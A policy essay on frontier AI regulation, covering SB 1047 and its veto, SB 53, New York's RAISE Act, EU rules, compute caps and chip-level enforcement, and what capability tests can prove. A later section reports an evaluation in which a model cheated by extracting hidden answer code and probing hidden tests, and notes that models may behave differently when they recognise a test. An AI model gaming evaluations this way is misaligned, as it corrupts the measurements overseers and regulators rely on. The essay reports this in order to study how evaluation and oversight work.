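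The release ban depended on an assessment of the model, but other duties applied regardless of the results. Cloud companies, for example, had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

The attorney general could have sought a penalty if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing would therefore have risked $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Those sums are small compared with a $500 million disaster, but a court could also have awarded damages and punitive damages. It could have made affiliated companies pay if they had arranged their corporate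 structure to escape liability. That would have eased the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer cannot pay what it owes, but only if its affiliates had enough money.

The bill required developers to take reasonable care and did not make them strictly liable. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Careful testing would have helped a developer defend itself, which gave it some reason to look for dangers. The bill also left existing rights to sue intact.

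### How the bill changed

The March 2024 version was stricter about testing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule them out had to take precautions, and could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued standards.

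The California Chamber of Commerce called these requirements infeasible (CalChamber (2024)). It argued that the bill would stop frontier training altogether because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The Chamber was right that such testing is impossible, but it overstated the problem, because a developer could still train without the certificate if it took the precautions.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing this early determination and requiring every covered developer to do a risk assessment. Its amendments also changed a duty to "refrain" from dangerous releases into a prohibition. From 2028 developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before release. The committee said the bill created neither a licensing regime nor a compute ban, though the compulsory certificate would have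 worked much like a licence issued by an auditor.

The August amendments removed the certificate, the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. Companies would have to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, rather than give "reasonable assurance" against it, and the state would have less power to punish them before any harm occurred. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account.

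The bill also lost a competition measure that would have required frontier developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and barred them from discriminating between customers. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the measure because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled much of the computing power and many of the models that start-ups needed. Anthropic had asked for the measure's removal, saying it was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

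### Whether opponents objected to testing or to liability

Anthropic objected mainly to the testing rules. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) opposed letting the state sue a company over inadequate tests when nothing had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and said it had found many ambiguities when applying its own scaling policy to a product launch. It proposed that companies write their own protocols, publish them and tell the truth about them. If a substandard protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if a customer or criminal had also played a part.

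Anthropic, one of the leading developers, thus preferred liability to state-enforced testing standards. But the liability it proposed depended on fault and would apply only after mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, by which point a company might be unable to pay. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It was still concerned mainly about the audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

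Other opponents objected to both parts. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the user who intended harm, not on a developer who could not foresee every misuse. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter that researchers had not yet developed the standard evaluations the bill relied on. She also warned that liability for other people's misuse would lead companies to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

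Liability for modified models was a serious problem, as the Assembly committee also recognised. Under SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible for altered copies unless someone retrained them with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing needed for a model to be covered. Citing OpenAI, the committee noted that a model's behaviour can begin to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text). GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many, according to a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who wrote that open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability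 for any adversarial re-training of their model". The final bill was milder than that, since it required reasonable care and set a compute limit on responsibility, but reasonable care is hard to define for a model that its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained of "new civil liability", but most of what it listed under that heading was protocols, audits and penalties for breaking the rules. It also argued that the thresholds would apply to start-ups, because at least three existing models had used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That figure applied only to retraining a model that the bill already covered, so a count of models trained from scratch did not show how many companies would exceed it. The firm was right that the version it criticised set no minimum cost for retraining, and the later amendments added the $10 million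 minimum.

OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to a state making the rules, arguing that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal agencies and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, IBM opposed it outright and Meta expressed concerns, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

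Companies objected early and in detail to the state judging their tests before any harm had occurred. Opposition to liability was strongest over open models. The record therefore doesn't support the idea that industry accepted testing and that liability defeated the bill. Testing and liability are hard to separate completely, because a developer became liable under the bill by breaking its safety duties. Lofgren's complaint that liability would rest on evaluations that did not exist applied to both.

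### The reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

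He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do, and cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security guidance as an example of the right approach. He did not reject safety protocols or ask the state to wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors", but did not mention liability.

His first objection had some force. If computing became so cheap that a dangerous model cost less than $100 million to train, the agency could not extend the law to it. But he treated counting computations and evaluating a system's "actual risks" as alternatives, and the bill did both. It used the compute threshold to decide which developers had to assess their models, and the results to decide whether they could release them.

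In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom had enlisted experts to help the state. Their working group's recommendations shaped Wiener's next AI safety bill.

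### What the states enacted

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also report on new models when they release them, notify the state of serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who report dangers. The law does not ban the release of dangerous models or create new liability for catastrophes.

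Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said developers would write their own protocols, publish them and "then they will have to follow them", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Her committee had added a requirement for outside audits in July, but the legislature dropped it before the final vote.

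SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed a law with much the same focus on size that he had criticised a year earlier. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a crude threshold matters less when the duties are lighter, but it suggests that the threshold alone did not make SB 1047 unacceptable to him.

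New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law follows SB 53 closely, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

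| Law | Main threshold | Ban on dangerous releases | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Yes | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, plus damages |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE as first passed | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
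| RAISE as amended | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

Later state laws addressed outside audits. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. California had removed a similar requirement from SB 53. In September 2026, California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which both concern private auditors of AI systems.

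Strict liability made less progress. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, stalled in committee in 2025. California passed a narrower liability law, AB 316, that year. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, including carelessness where the law requires it.

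### Europe passed both testing duties and strict liability

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

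The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped injured people prove that someone's fault had caused their harm, by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Critics had argued that the directive was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and a revised law on defective products.

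That revised law, the Product Liability Directive, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, a court presumes it was defective, so a breach of a testing duty may sometimes help the victim's case.

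The directive leaves large gaps in liability for catastrophic harm from AI. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it does not cover businesses' losses or purely financial losses. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In most cases a company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which might protect the developer of a model whose dangerous ability no test could yet find.

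Even so, the EU adopted strict liability for defective AI products in 2024, the same year as its testing duties. The liability proposal that failed was based on fault. This is evidence that testing does not generally displace liability, though lawmakers were updating a 1985 product law, which is easier than creating strict liability from scratch.

### Attempts to block state laws

Some federal politicians wanted to stop states from regulating AI, even by the milder methods. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on 1 July. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some states' federal broadband funding at risk. An executive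 order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* pursued a milder version of the same goal by asking California to keep its rules consistent with federal ones. The threat of pre-emption may have made states more cautious, but the dispute was over whether they could regulate frontier AI at all. Opponents who wanted to block even disclosure laws were unlikely to accept liability laws instead.

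### Why the pattern does not prove crowding out

American states kept disclosure, incident reporting and audits, and gave up release bans and most new liability. The political version of the crowding-out claim predicts this result, but ordinary bargaining would also produce it, because lawmakers tend to give up the provisions that regulated companies resist most. The bans in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act depended on assessments of each model, so removing the bans also weakened evaluation-based governance by leaving tests with fewer consequences.

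Better evidence for crowding out comes from what SB 1047's opponents said about federal testing. A coalition of industry associations told the state Senate that a federal agency was already preparing testing guidelines and that President Biden's executive order required developers to share safety results. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts. OpenAI also cited the order, along with its own support for a bill to give the federal testing institute congressional backing. Newsom then cited the institute's work in his veto message. Opponents may have had other motives, but federal testing gave them a respectable reason to reject a binding state law.

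Federal testing does not seem to have been the main obstacle to a stronger California law. Trump scaled it back by revoking Biden's order in January 2025, less than four months after the veto, but Wiener still dropped the release ban and the liability provisions, and Newsom signed the weaker bill.

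## Limits on computing power: from reporting thresholds to proposed caps

The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union use training compute only to decide which developers have extra duties. A company that carries out those duties can do a training run of 10²⁷ operations under all three laws, whereas a compute cap set below that level would forbid the run.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, defends thresholds of this kind as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the skill appeared abruptly in versions trained with about 2 × 10²² operations.

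### How to count a training run

The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model of the usual design is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Predicting the next token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

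Take a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only about a third of the 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers above that threshold to report to the federal government. It set a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second combined with fast networking.

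The formula covers only the main training run, and developers and regulators have no agreed standard for what else to include. Most published estimates leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU counts all computing meant to improve the model before release, including what is used to generate artificial training data. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations on the main run and 2 × 10²⁴ on artificial data would be below the EU threshold if only the main run counted, but above it under the EU's method. Regulators also depend on developers to report these figures honestly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check them.

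### Why a fixed number loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after three years a training run of 10²⁶ operations can do what once took 27 times as many. A regulator trying to hold abilities at their original level would have to lower a 10²⁶ cap to about 3.7 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold at which the EU now asks only for tests.

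The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build their proposal around it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. That is about 2.5 times a year, or 16 times over three years, compared with 27 times at the threefold rate. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found that among more than 5,000 openly available models, the size needed to reach a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. Size isn't the same as training compute, because a developer can train a small model for longer, and Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

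These rates are averages, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would undo about two years of adjustments to a cap, possibly before the regulator noticed.

A reporting threshold can still work when it is somewhat outdated, because at worst a few models escape scrutiny or a few harmless ones receive it. Errors in a cap are more serious, because a cap set too high permits dangerous training runs and one set too low forbids useful work.

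### A pause button built into the chips

Proposals for a worldwide cap go back at least to November 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Later proposals focused more on enforcement.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call their version a "Compute Pause Button". They chose compute as the trigger because tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody has thought of, although they would use broad tests to reset the limit as algorithms improve. They cite 10²⁵ FLOP as a common first ceiling in regulatory proposals. Most of their paper is about making the limit hard to break.

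One method is an offline licence. A chip leaves the factory licensed for a fixed number of operations, then stops or slows drastically until its owner obtains a new licence from a regulator. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can deliver the licence on a physical device. Intel already sells processors with features that customers activate after purchase.

The budget applies to a single chip, but a cap has to limit a whole training run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a standard number format. At half that speed, it would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 23 days. Ten thousand such chips, each within its own licence, could together carry out a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so whoever issues the licences has to know which chips are working together.

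A more ambitious design deals with this by having the chips record their computation. Each one would sit in a sealed case with a small supervising processor. When it passed a result to another chip, it would attach a record of all the computation behind that result, so an inspector could calculate the total for the finished model. Nobody has built this at scale, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect it to need several years of research. Licences enforced by software on existing chips could be ready within a year, but a well-funded developer might be able to tamper with them.

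Al Ramiah and colleagues are less hopeful about limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which was meant to stop anyone from assembling a large cluster. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed. The rest of the plan is closer to ordinary trade regulation, with a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, export controls and limits on production. They do not claim that governments are ready to adopt any part of the plan.

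### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think building superintelligence with current methods would probably kill everyone. They drafted the articles of a treaty for a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto its decisions.

The limits are much lower than those in any current law:

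| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty, for further training of existing models | Ban |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty, for new models | Ban |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting |
| 10²⁶ | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reporting to the federal government |

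Training the 400-billion-parameter model above would take 36 times as many operations as the treaty would permit. Many models already in use would also exceed the limit if they were trained today. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. Owners could keep running these models. The separate limit of 10²³ operations is meant to stop anyone from substantially improving them, since models that anyone can download could not be recalled.

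Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they set the ban low partly to leave room for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ would match one of today's 10²⁶ runs in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and methods of training outside monitored facilities. These restrictions go further beyond ordinary regulation than anything else in the proposal, and Scher and colleagues call them "normally a bad idea". But a cap would be hard to maintain without them, because inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller collections of chips, and eventually home computers.

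The technical body that runs the treaty could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe, and could let exempt projects exceed the computing limit under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted, and chips could keep running existing services. These exemptions would preserve much of AI's present value, though someone would have to decide when a medical model had become too general to qualify.

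To verify all this, governments would first have to find the chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The threshold also fits the training limits, because under favourable assumptions 16 chips could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would watch declared facilities with cameras and measure their power use, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a job to check that its owner had described it truthfully. If they couldn't establish what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

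A large facility would be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find 100,000 chips in one place, and probably 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. New chips would be easier to track from the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features.

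Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up. They think American and Chinese leaders are not worried enough about superintelligence. They don't say that testing reassured those leaders, so the lack of a treaty isn't direct evidence that testing crowded one out.

### Whether the hardware is ready

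In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated how close 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips were to working. Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls are usable now. The measures a treaty would depend on most still need research: meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and remote off-switches that resist tampering.

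Built-in meters would take roughly five and a half to eight years to come into wide enough use: 18 months to four years for development, then another four years to spread. If algorithms improved threefold a year throughout, a training run of a given size could by then match one that needed at least 400 times as much compute at the start. Governments may also lose the ability to require the meters by then, because it depends on a few manufacturers dominating the market.

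The draft treaty avoids part of the delay by relying on physical inspections, which need no new technology. But inspections are labour-intensive and can't cover every site continuously without instruments, which are unproven against deliberate evasion. In one set of experiments with cooperative users, software identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy. No one has systematically tested it on workloads designed to look like something else.

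Developers could also hide a large training run by splitting it up. BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, which a developer could in theory present as 58 separate runs of 10²², each small enough to go unmonitored under the treaty. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It isn't clear that training this way can keep pace with the largest models, so for now it makes a low cap harder to enforce than a high one.

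*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a standard short of perfect security. A state with a specialised laboratory can defeat the protection on one chip, but doing the same to thousands, one at a time, would be implausibly expensive. It may be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification. The more serious danger is a hidden flaw that a government introduces at the factory, because every chip in the production run would have it.

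### Small models, long thinking and other countries

Critics of caps point out that much harm takes very little computing power. Puri simulated disinformation campaigns, sexual extortion, voice-cloning fraud and similar schemes using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Nearly all of them would fit on consumer-grade hardware. Ten older Nvidia chips, available to anyone second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would have been enough for every campaign he studied. Limits tight enough to catch such schemes would do more harm than good, because common business and academic uses, such as predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than the schemes did.

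This is a strong argument against relying on compute limits for everything. It is weaker against a cap on the largest runs, because supporters of that cap want to prevent superintelligence and mass-casualty attacks, not voice-cloning fraud. Puri also assumed that models of this size could carry out the campaigns, which he says is not fully proven. His argument would extend to the larger dangers only if compression continues until small models can do what now worries people about large ones. A cap on training would slow that process by limiting the large models from which developers make smaller ones, but couldn't reverse it.

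A developer can also make a model more capable by using more computing power when it runs, letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability which would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ with this extra computing. Neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's order counted computing at the time of use. Tools and software around the model can also add ability without more training.

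One reply is to monitor use as well. Ansari examined 20 ways to do so, and 15 of them build on technology that large providers already run commercially. They work best when the provider cooperates. Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and they largely cannot reach people who run models on their own computers. The draft treaty would make monitoring easier because its inspectors would already be in the data centres. But it says use would probably be harder to police than training, and it accepts that gap because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement predates Claude Mythos Preview and Astra, and negotiators would have to reassess it for current models.

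A long-standing objection to halting AI development is that it would continue abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no others did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. To encourage countries to join, they propose a treaty that would let members buy and use AI chips under supervision and deny nonmembers both the chips and the equipment to make them. Persistent violators would face sanctions and, eventually, direct action to disrupt their projects.

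This works only while outsiders can't make good chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry. Many governments would also object to depending on chips that Washington and Beijing could switch off. Sharing that power among more countries might ease the objection, but nobody has worked out a detailed arrangement.

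### Stopping construction instead of training

A government can also limit computing power by restricting data centres. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law. The halt would cover any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define, and any site of more than 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

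The bill would let existing data centres keep operating and would not limit the size of a training run. A 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 H100s if each one, with its share of cooling and networking, drew 1.4 kilowatts. At half their rated speed, those chips would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than six months. The bill would restrain the growth of the industry's total computing power but still allow runs a hundred times larger than the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

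The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws meeting many conditions and had expressly lifted it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, which would bring back licensing in another form. They would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and affected communities would have a right to reject them. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, a broader restriction than one covering only advanced chips.

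Sanders's reasons only partly overlap with those given for the treaty. The bill's findings quote the pause letter of 2023, the superintelligence statement of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". But many of the other quotations are from technology executives predicting that AI will replace workers, and the bill often gives the speaker's personal fortune alongside. Combining safety and economic concerns could bring in supporters who would never campaign against superintelligence. It also makes the halt harder to end, because even if AI were proved safe, the conditions on jobs, wealth and electricity bills would still have to be met.

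In November 2026 some voters also voted on local ballot measures about data centres, which gave them the kind of direct say Sanders wants for affected communities. These votes are poor evidence of support for a compute cap, since people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or water use without having a view on how large a model should be. A local refusal reduces the country's computing power only if the developer can't find another town to accept the project.

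## How liability, licensing and compute rules depend on the science of testing

A government can stop a data centre without knowing what any model can do, but most other structural measures require that knowledge at some point, whether to set a limit, price a risk or decide how much a developer owes. How well those measures would work therefore depends partly on what tests can prove.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote two papers in late 2024 on what AI evaluations can show. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a computer during a test can do at least that much. If a model fails to break in, the testers may not have found the right way to use it.

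Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Researchers at Google then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent of them in a single attempt and all of them in several.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list what must be true before a model's failure on a test counts as evidence of safety. The testers must have thought of every way the model could do harm. A model that fails their harmless substitute tasks must also be unable to do the harmful ones. And the testers must have drawn out everything the model can do.

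Developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since testers need only do better than the attackers. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. The assumptions are much harder to justify for harm that a model does on its own. The model may find methods that no person has thought of, and nobody knows how to show that testers have reached the limit of its abilities. Models also sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently.

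Predicting what the next model will do depends on seven assumptions. Testers must foresee the new dangers, choose good tests for the warning signs and draw out the current model's full ability on them. The warning signs must be necessary steps towards the danger, and they must appear early enough for someone to act. Testers must also track all the inputs that make models more capable and use them to make accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could probably track the inputs, but they see no way to guarantee an early warning, because a warning sign and the danger could appear at the same time.

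### Three scores for one model

By 2026 even a success could be hard to interpret. In June METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is different from how long the model can keep running.

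Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. In another, it used interim submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would score its work. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
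|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If a law banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, the scoring method would determine whether Sol could be released. It would be legal if cheating counted as failure, and illegal under either of the other methods.

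METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol is below even the High level for self-improvement, which is lower than Critical. METR did not address that claim.

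OpenAI also had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, although METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's review. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. A court or a licensing office would need evidence that the developer could not withhold.

### What a court needs to know

Negligence depends partly on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a Senate proposal summarised by the Office of Sen. Blackburn, would write this into federal law through a duty to prevent and mitigate "foreseeable harm to users". A court could find a harm foreseeable because the developer's tests had revealed it, or because a careful developer would have run a test that revealed it.

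Suppose a developer had relied on GPT-4 Turbo's 5 percent score and criminals had then used the model to exploit buffer overflows. A court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have tested the model with better supporting software. The Google researchers' published result would make that hard question easy, so the legal standard rises as testing improves. A court can sometimes find carelessness without a capability test. Leaving a model's weights on an unprotected server is careless whatever the model can do, and an earlier accident can make the next one foreseeable.

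Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but still has to prove that the model caused the harm. If a model breaks into a company's computers on its own, the logs may be enough to show what happened. If a person uses the model to do harm, the developer can argue that the person would have succeeded without it.

The laboratory trial of Tern, the hypothetical licence applicant, shows how a test could settle this. Of 100 volunteers with only the internet, 12 succeeded, compared with 31 of the 100 who used the model with its safeguards off. About 12 of those 31 would probably have succeeded anyway, so the other 19, or 61 percent, succeeded because of the model. Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so a victim of someone who used the unprotected model could win. With the safeguards on, 14 succeeded, but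 only two of them, or 14 percent, did so because of the model, so the victim would probably lose.

The trial's groups of 100 were small enough that the true figure for the unprotected model could be well under half. The trial also used a harmless task as a substitute for making a pathogen, so its results again depend on the assumption that the substitute is a good one.

To set punitive damages under Weil's proposal, a court must estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is harder to establish than causation. In his drug-trial example, a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe produces an award of $2 billion. An estimate of 0.02 percent would reduce the award to $200 million, and 2 percent would raise it to $20 billion. A capability test provides only part of that estimate. The court must also judge how likely the model was to use the ability, or someone was to misuse it, and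 whether other defences would have worked.

Weil argues that, under such uncertainty, juries only need to avoid consistently erring in one direction. But tests that give only a lower bound do err in one direction, so if juries took them at face value, awards would tend to be too small and developers would take too little care. Better records of incidents could help. The Office of Sen. Blackburn has outlined an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control.

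### What an insurer needs to know

An insurer faces the same uncertainty before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover, and the insurer can only estimate that the annual chance of a claim for the full amount is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected cost is between $100,000 and $10 million a year. A cautious insurer would charge close to the higher figure or refuse cover, so a safe developer might pay nearly a hundred times what its risk justified. Tests could narrow the range, though the price would also depend on the developer's customers and safeguards.

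*Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses a plan by Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, that links liability to testing. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could volunteer for certification and yearly audits. Victims could not sue participating developers over customers' misuse of their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer would still be liable if its model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

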